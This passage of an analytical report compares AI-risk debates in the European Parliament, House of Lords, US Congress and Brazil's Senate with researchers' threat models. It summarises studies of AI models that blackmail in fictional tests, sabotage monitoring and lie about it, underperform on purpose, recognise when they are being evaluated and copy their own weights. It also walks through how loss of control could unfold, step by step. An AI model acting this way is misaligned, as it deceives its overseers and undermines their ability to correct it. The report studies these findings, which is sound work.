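According to Insurance Journal (2025), McCallum also said that terrorists were already using AI for propaganda and to scout targets, and that states were using it to manipulate elections and improve cyberattacks. Peers quoted only his warning about future danger. The article mentioned the *Terminator* films just before that warning, so some readers will have read it with the films in mind, an association McCallum had tried to avoid.

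Fairfax gave no source for the 10% to 25% estimate. It most likely comes from a 2023 podcast interview in which Amodei spoke of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Amodei's estimate included misuse of AI by people or nations as well as failures of the systems themselves. *Cheat Sheet* (Torres, 2026), a page of notes for activists who meet US legislators, uses similar wording, "civilizational catastrophe". Such a catastrophe could kill a great many people without ending humanity, so Fairfax's version is stronger than the original. The number is one person's judgement and is not based on a calculation.

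The blackmail claim changed most. In these tests, researchers give an AI model an ordinary business goal in a fictional company, then create a conflict, for example by letting the model learn that it will be replaced. The House of Lords Library told peers about a study in which models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands in a "hypothetical corporate environment". Goldsmith said that the event was an experiment but did not say that the company and the engineer were fictional. He called it "a glimpse of what losing control looks like", although the researchers controlled the whole test.

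The retellings on 29 January were even looser. The Bishop of Hereford spoke of "early experimental examples of super AI", though the tests used ordinary models of the time. Markham then said that AI "has taken to blackmail" without mentioning an experiment, so someone who heard only Markham could reasonably have believed that an AI system had blackmailed a real person.

Although the setting was fictional, the model made the threat without being told to. The test is therefore evidence that a model may act against its operators when its goal or survival is at stake. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in real use, because the researchers designed the situation to provoke it.

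### Films illustrate more than they supply

Fairfax was the only speaker in the two January debates to use a film to describe the danger. He recommended *Ex Machina*, "where the AI does not allow the plug to be pulled out". But he traced his interest to a book, *The Silicon Idol*, which he had read as a young man, decades before the film appeared.

Fairfax mentioned the film at the point where he might have explained why a machine would resist being switched off. A listener who has seen it can picture the scene and may not notice that the explanation is missing.

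Other members mentioned fiction mainly to distance themselves from it. Strasburger said that many experts consider such scenarios possible and "not mere science fiction", and Amin told Brazil's senators much the same about the Google chatbot. Amin also referred to Orwell, but only as a joke.

Legislators can also use the same familiar image to argue opposite things. Baroness Cass wanted a law before "the genie is out of the bottle", while Booker and Dally used the genie to say that it was too late to put AI back. Decades of films may still have gradually made a rebellious machine the first thing people think of when they hear about AI. Transcripts can't be used to test that, because members wouldn't mention an influence they hadn't noticed.

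### Does it matter that the words are borrowed?

Legislators have to rely on specialists for AI, as they do for other technical subjects such as medicines and bridges. García Martínez found that MPs typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and that some peers have none. Between 80% and 85% of the parliamentarians in the first round of briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI.

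Borrowing is also normal on less dramatic subjects. On 8 January Baroness Browning quoted the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, which wants AI safety to cover financial, societal, reputational and mental health harms as well as physical ones. Clement-Jones asked for a definition of safety that covered the same harms, without crediting the institution. Stevenson told the Lords on 29 January that he had consulted no "other agency, alive or automatic", but then thanked a research centre at Glasgow University for recent discussions. If legislators may borrow from engineers and academics, borrowing from campaigners can't be wrong in itself. Fairfax, Ritchie, Hunt and Foster also said where their help came from.

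The better objection is that counting speakers can overstate how many independent judgements they represent. When several peers cite the same statement, the same 3% figure and the same experiment, their views are closer to one judgement than to several. Nine of the 12 members who spoke on 8 January raised loss of control, but this doesn't mean that nine people had examined the evidence separately and reached the same view. The objection applies equally to industry's arguments, but it is harder to act on there because companies do much of their persuading in ministerial meetings that leave no transcript.

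Relying on specialists also works better when members hear from specialists who disagree. Most of the speakers in January cited only alarmed experts. Tarassenko had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. He told the Lords on 29 January that Hinton thought superintelligence might be close, that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thought it was a long way off, and that Amodei and Hassabis were somewhere in between. He proposed a commission that would question all four.

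## Which scenarios recur, and how do they match researchers' threat models?

Of the twelve scenarios compared, seven came up in all four legislatures and none in only one. Most have a counterpart in researchers' threat models. The match is loosest for loss of control, where legislators usually describe the outcome but not how it would come about.

In the table, "several" means that at least three members raised the scenario in the same debate, and "one or two" means that no more than two did in any debate. A joint letter or proposal from members of Congress counts as a debate, and this rule determines the US entries for lost jobs and biological weapons. The tallies for the European Parliament had no category for three of the scenarios. The last column shows which of the four families is closest to each scenario.

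| Scenario | European Parliament | House of Lords | US Congress | Brazil's Senate | Nearest family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked media, false information or fraud | Several | One or two | Several | One or two | Misuse |
| People lose control of AI | Several | Several | Several | One or two | Misalignment |
| Unfair automated decisions | Several | One or two | One or two | Several | Misalignment or mistakes |
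| Lost jobs | Several | One or two | Several | One or two | Structural harm |
| Harm to children | One or two | One or two | Several | Several | Unclear |
| Falling behind rivals, or depending on their AI | Several | One or two | Several | One or two | Structural harm, in part |
| Harm from regulating AI | Several | One or two | Several | Several | None |
| Surveillance | Several | One or two | None found | One or two | Structural harm |
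| War and autonomous weapons | One or two | Several | One or two | None found | Mistakes or structural harm |
| Cyberattacks | Not counted | Several | Several | One or two | Misuse |
| Biological weapons | Not counted | One or two | Several | None found | Misuse |
| AI companies using creative work without paying | Not counted | Several | Several | Several | None |

The columns cover different years, with the European and Brazilian debates from 2023 and 2024, the Lords debates from 2026, and the American material from 2023 to 2026. The US column is also the least complete, so its "none found" for surveillance is weak evidence that nobody in Congress worries about it.

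The scenarios raised in only one legislature are narrower. In June 2023, 11 members of the European Parliament feared that police would have to do without AI tools, a concern that no member of the other legislatures raised. John McGuire's fear of a model that stops US forces from killing seems to be unique to Congress.

### Matching the scenarios to the four families

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) sorted harms into the four families by what would prevent them, and so asked who, if anyone, has bad intent. The user does in misuse, the AI system does in misalignment, and nobody does in mistakes or structural harm. They say that the families overlap and do not cover everything.

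*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both ordinary errors and loss of control. More than 100 experts worked on the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, so it is probably the closest thing to an agreed list.

Faked media, fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons are the easiest scenarios to match to researchers' threat models, because all of them involve a person who wants to do harm. The evidence varies. Bengio and colleagues call the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images well documented, though nobody has good data on how common it is. For biological weapons, the evidence comes mostly from tests. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the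 models would help novices make such weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that criminal misuse, damage to the information people rely on and risks to critical systems already stand out in actual incidents. The misuse that members of all four legislatures raised is therefore also the misuse with the most real cases behind it.

Using a "nudifier" app to make a fake nude of a classmate is misuse of AI in the ordinary sense, but not as Shah and colleagues define it. They count only harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, and the developer of a nudifier intends this harm. Their paper is about safeguards that developers can build, which do not help when the developer wants the harm. The European Parliament chose a ban, which does not depend on the developer's goodwill.

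Surveillance falls outside that definition for the same reason. Police who scan a crowd for wanted faces are using the software as its maker intended. Shah and colleagues mention surveillance among structural risks, because AI could make dictatorships more stable. Marcel Kolaja raised a similar fear when he asked MEPs to imagine the worst politician in their country with such a tool. Patrick Breyer's complaint about false alerts is less similar, because it describes a mistake.

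Unfair decisions are the most surprising match. Shah and colleagues' first example of misalignment is software that disproportionately rejects loan applicants from minority groups. They define misalignment as harm that a system "knowingly" causes against its developer's intent, but they count a system as knowing if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, where someone could in principle find it, even if the system cannot put it into words. A learned tendency to mark down applicants from one group is therefore misalignment, while a tasteless joke to a user at a funeral is a mistake, because nobody told the system about the funeral.

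By this definition, the 11 MEPs who warned about discrimination in June 2023 were warning about misalignment, and they outnumbered the five who raised loss of control. The misalignment is mild, because the loan software has no long-term goal that hiding its behavior would serve. Carlos Viana's example in Brazil's Senate, a loan refused because of a relative's debts, may not be misalignment. If the lender wants the software to consider relatives' debts, the software is doing what its developers and users intended.

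Bengio and colleagues do not cover bias in the 2026 edition. They covered it in the 2025 edition, along with privacy, copyright and the environment, but the new edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced capabilities and leaves the others to bodies such as a United Nations scientific panel. Comparing legislators' concerns with the 2026 edition alone would therefore make legislators look more out of step with researchers than they are, because other researchers study these harms. The MIT repository gives discrimination its own domain.

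Harm to children doesn't fit a single family because it can happen in several ways. An adult who makes sexual images of a child is misusing AI. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager may be showing sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which Shah and colleagues class as misalignment. In one experiment they describe, users told a model whether they liked an argument before asking for its opinion, and its answer matched theirs 80% of the time. This is probably because the people who rated answers during training preferred ones that agreed with them. A chatbot trained this way might also go along with a teenager's despair, although nobody has shown that this happened in the cases legislators cite. Isolation that builds up over months of use is closer to structural harm. Bengio and colleagues report that companion apps have tens of millions of users and that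 a small share of these users show signs of increased loneliness.

The families combine in war. Shah and colleagues think mistakes alone will rarely cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering catches most of them. They make an exception for military use, where the stakes are extreme and competition may push commanders to deploy a system anyway. Baroness Antrobus gave the Lords much the same account of the strike on a school in Minab, blaming an out-of-date database and the pace of targeting.

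### Jobs, dependence and competition as one threat model

Legislators usually raise lost jobs, reliance on foreign suppliers and the race with rivals as separate worries. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats them as parts of one process through which people could permanently lose influence over their own societies, even if no AI system ever sought power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. Someone who works earns money and can buy coffee, so farmers, shippers and cafés have a reason to supply it. Wages have made up about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, workers lose much of that income, and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

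Competition makes this hard to stop, because a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that does not. Political resistance also weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to listen to them. The companies can use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, and a harsher one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

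Several of the legislators' warnings fit this account. Lost jobs are an early step. The contracts Baroness Kidron described, which a government cannot leave, are a small example of handing over control, as are the decisions that Brazilian senators did not want machines to make. The member who warned about falling behind presented it as a danger to avoid, but in this model the pressure not to fall behind drives the whole process.

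None of the members described above connected the parts of this scenario. Lord Strasburger came closest when he warned that most people might become obsolete, but he described a small group causing this on purpose. Members usually describe a lost job as lost income. Kulveit and colleagues add that workers who are no longer needed also lose the power to strike, to bargain and to steer the economy by what they buy.

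*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents this scenario as a flowchart in which capable AI spreads, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Because no single system or event causes the harm, much of the protection has to come late in this sequence, by managing how AI enters society and by meeting people's needs. Members of national parliaments seldom propose meeting those needs, and in Chueri and Törnberg's count, compensation was the least common response to AI at work.

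The forecast is open to serious objections. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, argues that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The employment evidence is also mixed so far. Bengio and colleagues cite studies published before December 2025 that found no effect on overall employment in the US or Denmark. Others found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and one found that writers on an online platform earned 5.2% less four months after ChatGPT appeared. These results support a warning about particular groups of workers, but they fall far short of showing that paid work will end. Kulveit and colleagues, however, are writing about much more capable systems than these studies measured.

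Before the current AI boom, Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) listed unsafe development races, economic displacement and human enfeeblement alongside misaligned systems as conditions that could lead to human extinction.

### Warnings that fit no family

The warning that regulation itself will do harm most clearly falls outside researchers' threat models. Eduardo Girão told Brazil's Senate that an AI regulator would bring "disguised censorship", a harm that a public authority would cause without any AI system failing or being misused. The same is true of warnings that regulation will drive away investors, overload start-ups with paperwork or deprive police of a tool.

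Researchers do consider one version of this problem, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. This covers the fear of useless or costly rules fairly well, but not Girão's fear that the rules would work as the government intended and silence its critics.

Copyright fits no better. The four families sort harms by what systems and their users do after the systems are built, but the harm artists complain of happens while a company is building its system. That harm can occur even if the finished system works perfectly. The MIT repository has a closer category, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, but it describes the effect on artists, not whether a company should have paid them.

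The scenario of falling behind in AI only partly matches researchers' threat models. A country that relies on a foreign supplier is exposed to structural harm, as Kidron argued, but a country that merely has less AI than its neighbour is not.

### Loss of control, link by link

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They say this would require systems that are capable of undermining control, tend to use that capability harmfully, and are deployed where they have the opportunity to do so. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, with some calling it implausible and others considering even extinction plausible.

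They separate this "active" loss of control from a "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. Kidron warned the Lords about the passive kind. Most other members meant the active kind, which can be broken into five links.

**Training produces unintended aims.** Developers reward behaviour rather than writing a model's goals into it, and the model may learn a different goal that earns the same reward. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

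Shah and colleagues give a more worrying, hypothetical example. Developers reward a coding system each time they deploy one of its changes, so it learns to get changes accepted, which is not quite the same as writing good code. The developers come to trust it, check it less and give it more permissions. The system then slips in a flaw that lets it release code without review.

Members almost never described how training could produce the wrong goals. Strasburger said that a system might seek power in pursuit of its long-term goals, but he did not say how it could come to have the wrong ones. Several peers borrowed the line that AI is "grown, not built", which refers to training but does not explain what can go wrong.

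This is also the link the DeepMind researchers are least certain about. They think models will very likely learn to plan, and that flawed rewards are very common. But they rate the chance that a model will generalise from its training to a harmful long-term goal as "very unlikely to plausible". No one in the Lords questioned this link, although it was where a sceptic could have pressed the other speakers hardest.

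**Tests can miss the problem.** According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use. During testing, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test of its alignment. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on a test of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A model that behaves well during testing may therefore behave differently afterwards.

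Legislators have mostly presented testing as the solution. Richard Blumenthal called for safety tests before release, Lord Leong told peers how many models the AI Security Institute had tested, and Lord Young was reassured that Anthropic had sent Mythos to the institute. After the break-ins of summer 2026, some members of Congress began to ask how testing could fail. Andrew Ogles and Delia Ramirez wrote to OpenAI about its test environments, and Ruben Gallego asked about AI systems that communicate in ways people cannot read. These questions concern whether a test can contain a system and whether people can monitor it. Legislators have hardly discussed whether a model can recognise a test and adjust its behaviour.

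**The system gains access.** According to Bengio and colleagues, it matters how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot with no other connections has few ways to copy itself to another computer, while an agent with a cloud computing account has more.

Legislators were most concrete about this link, probably because they know hospitals, banks and power grids better than they know machine learning. Josh Hawley spoke of agents that crash an emergency room, and Ted Lieu wanted a human in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Members usually named the target but not how the system would reach it. As an exception, 19 House Democrats wrote in an August 2026 letter that a model had used an unknown security flaw to leave its test environment.

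**The system acts against its overseers.** Members told their most vivid stories about this link. Milan Uhrík told MEPs about a chatbot that chose its own survival over a human's, and Esperidião Amin told senators about one that expressed fear of being switched off. Lord Goldsmith described the blackmail experiment, the only one of the three cases that involved an action.

In other laboratory tests, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Like the blackmail experiment, these tests are better evidence that models can act this way than that they often will.

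**People cannot correct it.** Members mentioned this link most often but explained it least. Lord Fairfax said that the machines would not let anyone pull the plug, Baroness Cass feared a point of no return, and Dr. Hiran told Brazil's senators that people would soon lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves. To avoid correction, a system would have to survive attempts to shut it down, for instance by copying itself to other computers. Bengio and colleagues report that models could not reliably complete important steps in this process, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. In one laboratory study, however, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and the model copied them to a new server.

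Strasburger explained this link by saying that if AI systems improve their own successors, people may have too little time to react. Shah and colleagues also consider such a feedback loop plausible, and plan for having little time to notice new problems.

Bengio and colleagues, who completed their assessment before the summer of 2026, concluded that current systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. They said that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. That judgement now looks partly out of date. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that internal agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside companies from supposedly secure environments. These incidents are real examples of the middle links but not of the last one, because the companies regained control.

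The incidents also highlight how differently legislators and researchers set limits on AI. The European Parliament wrote a list of forbidden uses, such as social scoring. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, international proposals for "red lines" cover what a system might do or be able to do, including unauthorised self-replication, deception, power-seeking and help with weapons. A law about uses applies once somebody puts a system to work, but the break-ins happened while companies were still testing their models.

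### State committees and research papers

Migineishvili and colleagues measured a similar gap between American state committees and published research. They compared the 18 committee reports with the March 2025 version of the MIT repository, which groups more than 700 risks from 65 documents into 24 subdomains. They counted any explicit mention of a risk, however brief, so "There is a risk that individual data is leaked" qualified but "data privacy is important" did not.

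| Risk | Share of research papers | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

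The papers and the state reports mentioned fraud at similar rates, and likewise inequality and worse jobs. They differed most on AI with its own goals, which nearly half of the papers mentioned and none of the state reports did. Half of the state reports mentioned systems that work worse for some groups of people, three times the share among the papers. The committees often blamed biased training data and hoped that more transparency would help.

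The study gives the share of state reports for cyberattacks and weapons as 13% in its text and 16% in its table. The table is probably right, because three of the 18 reports would be 16.7%, or 16% with the decimals dropped, as they seem to be elsewhere in the table. Two reports would be 11%, so no whole number of reports gives 13%.

The overall difference between the two sets of documents was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). The findings on individual risks are less certain. The researchers flagged five of the 24 subdomains using a 90% confidence threshold, but two or three could have passed it by chance. The gap on AI with its own goals is so large that it is unlikely to be one of these.

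The meaning of the 48% is less clear. Migineishvili and colleagues use the papers to represent research in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, and related fields such as AI ethics and technology governance, though they concede that human-computer interaction is not the repository's home discipline. The repository also selects documents that classify AI risks, which will naturally mention more risks than a committee report that also covers jobs, schools and the state's own use of AI. So the 48% is not the share of AI researchers who worry about misaligned systems, and a lower figure for state reports on almost any risk would be unsurprising. The two risks that the researchers flagged as significantly more common in the state reports, unequal performance and lack of transparency, are therefore more informative.

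The state reports resemble the debate in Brazil's Senate on 10 December 2024, when three senators raised discrimination and none raised loss of control, and look nothing like the House of Lords debate in January 2026. Timing explains some of this, because the state reports came out before the break-ins of summer 2026. The committees' approach may explain more, because they discussed AI largely sector by sector, from health and education to transport and farming, and a system with aims of its own doesn't belong to any sector. The European Parliament's list of uses had the same effect in June 2023, because facial recognition fit on the list and a machine that nobody could switch off did not.

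## What do the debates leave out, and does it matter?

Legislators hardly ever mention harm to AI systems themselves or AI models that behave differently when tested, though safety researchers discuss both dangers. Members of at least one chamber did raise each of five other topics that the debates seemed likely to leave out, though sometimes only in part.

In the table, "raised" means a member described the danger, and "in part" means a member described a piece of it or something close to it.

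| Possible gap | European Parliament | House of Lords | US Congress | Brazil's Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful models used inside companies before release | Not found | In part | Raised | Not found |
| AI speeding up AI research | Not found | Raised | Raised | Not found |
| Models that behave differently when tested | Not found | Not found | Witnesses only | Not found |
| Biological weapons | Not counted | Raised | Raised | Not found |
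| A small group using AI to seize power | In part | Raised | Not found | Not found |
| Slow loss of human influence | In part | In part | Not found | In part |
| Welfare of AI systems | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

"Not found" is stronger evidence in some columns than in others. The American material is a selection of hearings, letters and interviews. The European count for March 2024 starts after the rapporteurs spoke, and they were the members most likely to explain the rules for the largest models. The Brazilian debates took place in 2024, before any test model had broken into another company's computers.

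### Testing the seven candidates

Legislators did discuss biological weapons. No peer mentioned them in the debate of 8 January 2026, but two did three weeks later. Lord Hunt told the House of Lords (2026) that Dario Amodei had warned of individuals developing biological weapons that could kill millions. Lord Strasburger added that a misaligned superintelligence might use biological threats "as leverage", which would not require a human attacker. US senators had raised the subject by 2024.

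On 8 January Lord Fairfax told the House of Lords (2026) that companies were developing machines that could improve themselves, and on 29 January Lord Patel said the danger would be greatest if superintelligence became "recursive". Kevin Kiley had made a similar point in the US House. All three described machines that take over their own design. AI research would speed up even before that, when a company's staff use AI to write code and run experiments but still make the decisions. None of the three described this earlier stage, although it would already leave legislators less time to act.

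Members of Congress began asking about unreleased models inside companies after the break-ins of summer 2026. In the Lords, Baroness Neville-Jones came closest to raising the subject when she said in January that AI researchers should not have to tell the world how far they had got, but "need to be required to tell government where they are". In Brazil, Marcos Pontes told the Senado Federal that the bill regulated the use of AI, not AI itself. Such a law does little to regulate a model that nobody outside the company uses yet.

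The omission about testing is the most serious, because legislators with different fears agree on testing as a remedy. On 29 January Lord Tarassenko asked the government to consider legally requiring companies to open their models for safety testing. Lord Markham wanted heavy investment in checking that models "really are aligned". The minister praised the AI Security Institute for testing more than 30 models. All three positions depend on models behaving in tests much as they would elsewhere, and the experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe give reason to doubt this. Patel said that people had got where they are partly through "lying and deviousness" and that machines could now do the same, but he did not apply the point to tests. A witness, Chris Painter, came closer when he told US senators that OpenAI's agents had cheated on a test and tried to hide it.

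Only Strasburger clearly described a small group using AI to seize power. Viscount Camrose quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but he used it to explain why some countries put speed before safety. In Strasbourg, Marcel Kolaja raised a smaller version of the same fear when he spoke of the "worst politician" with a remote control for spying. Neither Strasburger nor Kolaja explained why AI would make seizing power easier. One explanation, according to Kulveit and colleagues, is that rulers who need fewer workers and taxpayers have less reason to listen to them.

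Speakers raised parts of the slow loss of influence scenario, but nobody put them together into an account of people losing political power. Pontes said that AI is an assistant and must not take a person's place in decisions, and that most of the problems with its use start when it does. Lord Clement-Jones warned about "deskilling". Baroness Kidron described a state that cannot leave its suppliers.

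No member said that an AI system could be harmed. Patel said that governing the technology would depend on "how we identify its consciousness", but this concerns how people should manage AI, not what they might owe it. When Esperidião Amin told Brazil's senators about a chatbot that said it feared being switched off, he presented the story as a warning to people.

### What the law covers without a speech

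The EU's AI Act covers several of the dangers that members of the European Parliament left out of their debates. The text Parliament adopted in March 2024 has a category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models so capable or so widely used that their failures could harm health, security or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

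A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, gives examples of these risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, hacking abilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, and problems of control. Elżbieta Kruk warned in June 2023 of digital minds that their creators could not control, but the only safeguards she listed were bans on particular uses and labels on AI-made content. Negotiators added the new category after that debate, so the law deals with loss of control more than the speeches did.

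The Act is weaker on models that a company has not yet released. It exempts some models that a company uses purely for its own internal processes, but not models with systemic risk. The more important exclusion is for models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers testing an unreleased model's hacking skills, even though a duty to assess the risk would be most useful before such a test begins.

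Brazil's Bill 2338 shows the same pattern. According to Vilela's article on the Senate vote, it bans systems that "select and attack targets without human intervention". None of the 12 senators who discussed the bill on 10 December 2024 mentioned such weapons. They had been addressed outside the debate, in a submission to the Senate's AI committee from Direitos na Rede (2024), a coalition of digital rights groups. The submission sets out detailed wording about weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control" or whose effects are unpredictable. According to the coalition's later analysis, Direitos na Rede (2025), systems can be added to the list of banned systems but not removed from it.

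The Senate also kept duties for general-purpose AI with systemic risk. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, mentioned them on the floor only when explaining why he was rejecting an amendment that would have limited them to systems already classed as high-risk, and nobody took up the point.

Other parts of the same report weakened the bill. Gomes said that the committee had made the preliminary risk assessment a recommended practice instead of an obligation. That assessment is where a developer might notice a danger that no legislator had thought of. He also opposed an amendment to exempt more systems, including some that businesses use internally, and pointed out that the bill already exempts testing and development before a system reaches the market. No senator in the debate questioned the existing exemption or the change to the risk assessment.

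Silence on a clause therefore doesn't show that senators neglected it. They had already dealt with 189 amendments in committee, so on the floor they argued about what was still in dispute. A clause may attract no speeches because everyone accepts it, as seems likely for the weapons ban, or because few people noticed it, as may be true of the optional assessment. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so only the bill's text and the committee papers can help tell them apart.

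Frequent debate about a risk is also poor evidence that the law protects against it. The House of Lords has talked about loss of control more than the European Parliament or Brazil's Senate, but the UK has no law that imposes duties on the developers of advanced models.

### Are researchers' lists a fair yardstick?

Identifying what the debates leave out requires a list of what legislators should have mentioned, and researchers disagree about what belongs on it. Baroness Bennett doubted that today's methods would lead to human-level AI. Tarassenko reminded peers that leading scientists disagree about how close superintelligence is, and researchers' lists differ on whether to include bias. A legislator who doesn't mention a danger may agree with the researchers who would leave it off.

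A fairer criterion is whether mentioning the danger would change a decision. The risk that models behave differently when tested meets this criterion, even for sceptics. If a model scores lower on a test of dangerous abilities than it could, the regulator will underestimate what it can do, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. AI welfare does not yet meet the criterion, since none of the bills discussed here depends on whether AI systems have welfare.

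Legislators can debate dangers that do not exist yet, and Baroness Harding gave peers a British example. A committee under Mary Warnock, which sat from 1982 to 1984, recommended a 14-day limit on research on human embryos when scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days. The rule has lasted 40 years. Hunt praised the same example, and Clement-Jones said that a Lords committee had recommended the approach for AI eight years earlier.

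The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. A laboratory can count an embryo's age in days, so everyone knows when it reaches the limit. Nobody has an equally simple measure of how much influence people have lost to machines, and a test of dangerous abilities is a good measure only if the model performs as well as it can.

Committees and ministries may also handle what plenary debates skip, and there is good evidence for this. Brazil's Senate committee held 14 public hearings and, according to the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024), devoted the one on 1 July 2024 to how to define and regulate "excessive" and "high" risk. In the UK, Baroness Lloyd told peers that the AI Security Institute shares evidence on the most serious risks with the Home Office and the national cybersecurity agency. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders planned a closed briefing for US lawmakers, so no transcript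 would show what they learned there. LaCasse reports that the speakers were to include Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

This is a good reason not to call legislators ignorant, but it does not remove the problem. Clement-Jones complained that the British institute has only advisory powers. In the US, the White House described a voluntary framework for AI security to a few technology companies and did not publish the details. More than two dozen AI safety advocates, from both left and right, asked for the details, and the group Protect Democracy went to court. Officials may be handling a danger well in private, but voters and most legislators cannot check.

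### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

A common political complaint is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people harmed by today's systems. Brando Benifei suggested something similar in June 2023, when he contrasted alarms from big technology companies with the risks Parliament was already addressing.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public less concerned about present harms. In three online experiments, about 10,800 people in the US and the UK saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its present harms or described its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were more concerned about present harms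 than about catastrophe.

That is fairly strong evidence about opinion, but weaker evidence about parliaments. Although people can easily add one worry to another, a peer with four minutes to speak has to choose which to raise.

The Lords debates support the complaint only in part. Control pushed other subjects out of the debate on 8 January, but not out of the year's business. The question on the order paper that day was about control, and no member except the minister mentioned discrimination, although the House of Lords Library had opened its briefing with privacy, bias, misinformation and cybersecurity risks. On 4 June, when the question was about a general AI law, the House discussed unfair automated decisions and copyright, and only one member raised loss of control. The Bishop of Hereford explicitly separated the subjects on 29 January, when he said that there was "another debate to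 be had" about jobs.

The government also responded more immediately to present harms. On 8 January, Lord Leong replied to speakers who mostly feared superintelligence, and offered research funding and international cooperation on that subject. On chatbots, he said the Technology Secretary had promised to look for further measures and had urged Ofcom, the communications regulator, to use its existing powers to protect children. Baroness Cass said she was worried about chatbots but "even more worried" about superintelligence, and she did not ask ministers to choose between the two.

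A better test of crowding out would count speeches about discrimination, jobs or children in one chamber before and after a surge of talk about extinction. No one seems to have published such a count for any of the four legislatures. The available evidence suggests that crowding out depends on how a debate is framed rather than on what legislators are able to care about.

### What legislators stress and safety researchers treat thinly

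The four families of risk, in turn, leave out copyright, which several speakers raised in three of the four legislatures. When Leong said that regulators should deal with AI at the point of use, Kidron replied that British law already protected creative work and that the government had wanted to "give it away". According to Vilela, Brazil's bill would require AI companies to notify and pay the creators whose work they use. Eduardo Girão objected that developers could not realistically identify their training material in such detail. Better safety engineering would not settle this argument, because it is about whether AI companies owe creators money.

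Dependence on foreign suppliers is similar. Kidron said a security expert had described American technology policy to her as "economic warfare", in which a country builds up its own industry while weakening those of both its allies and its adversaries. She asked for audits on British soil, purchasing that builds up domestic firms and "the ultimate power to say no". Researchers' idea of loss of control does not cover this worry, because the American supplier could still correct the system.

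Dismissal by algorithm most clearly shows the difference between the harms legislators raise and the failures Shah and colleagues define. If software unfairly marks down one group of workers against its developer's intent, Shah and colleagues would call that misalignment if the system does so knowingly and a mistake if it does not. If the software instead ranks workers exactly as the employer intends and dismisses the lowest, nothing has failed by their definitions. Humberto Costa's complaint to Brazil's senators still applies, because the worker has lost a livelihood and has no person to appeal to.

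Researchers' omissions should be judged as fairly as legislators'. A safety report that leaves out copyright, labour law and trade has not necessarily neglected them, since other specialists study those subjects. But it would be a mistake to give a legislature the safety report alone as a complete list of what can go wrong.

### Decisions that the gaps affect

Brazil's Bill 2338 is the clearest case, because deputies can still change it. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported in June that the Chamber was still drafting its text and that its president wanted talks with the Senate before a vote. A month later, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026) reported that Congress had put off the vote until after the elections.

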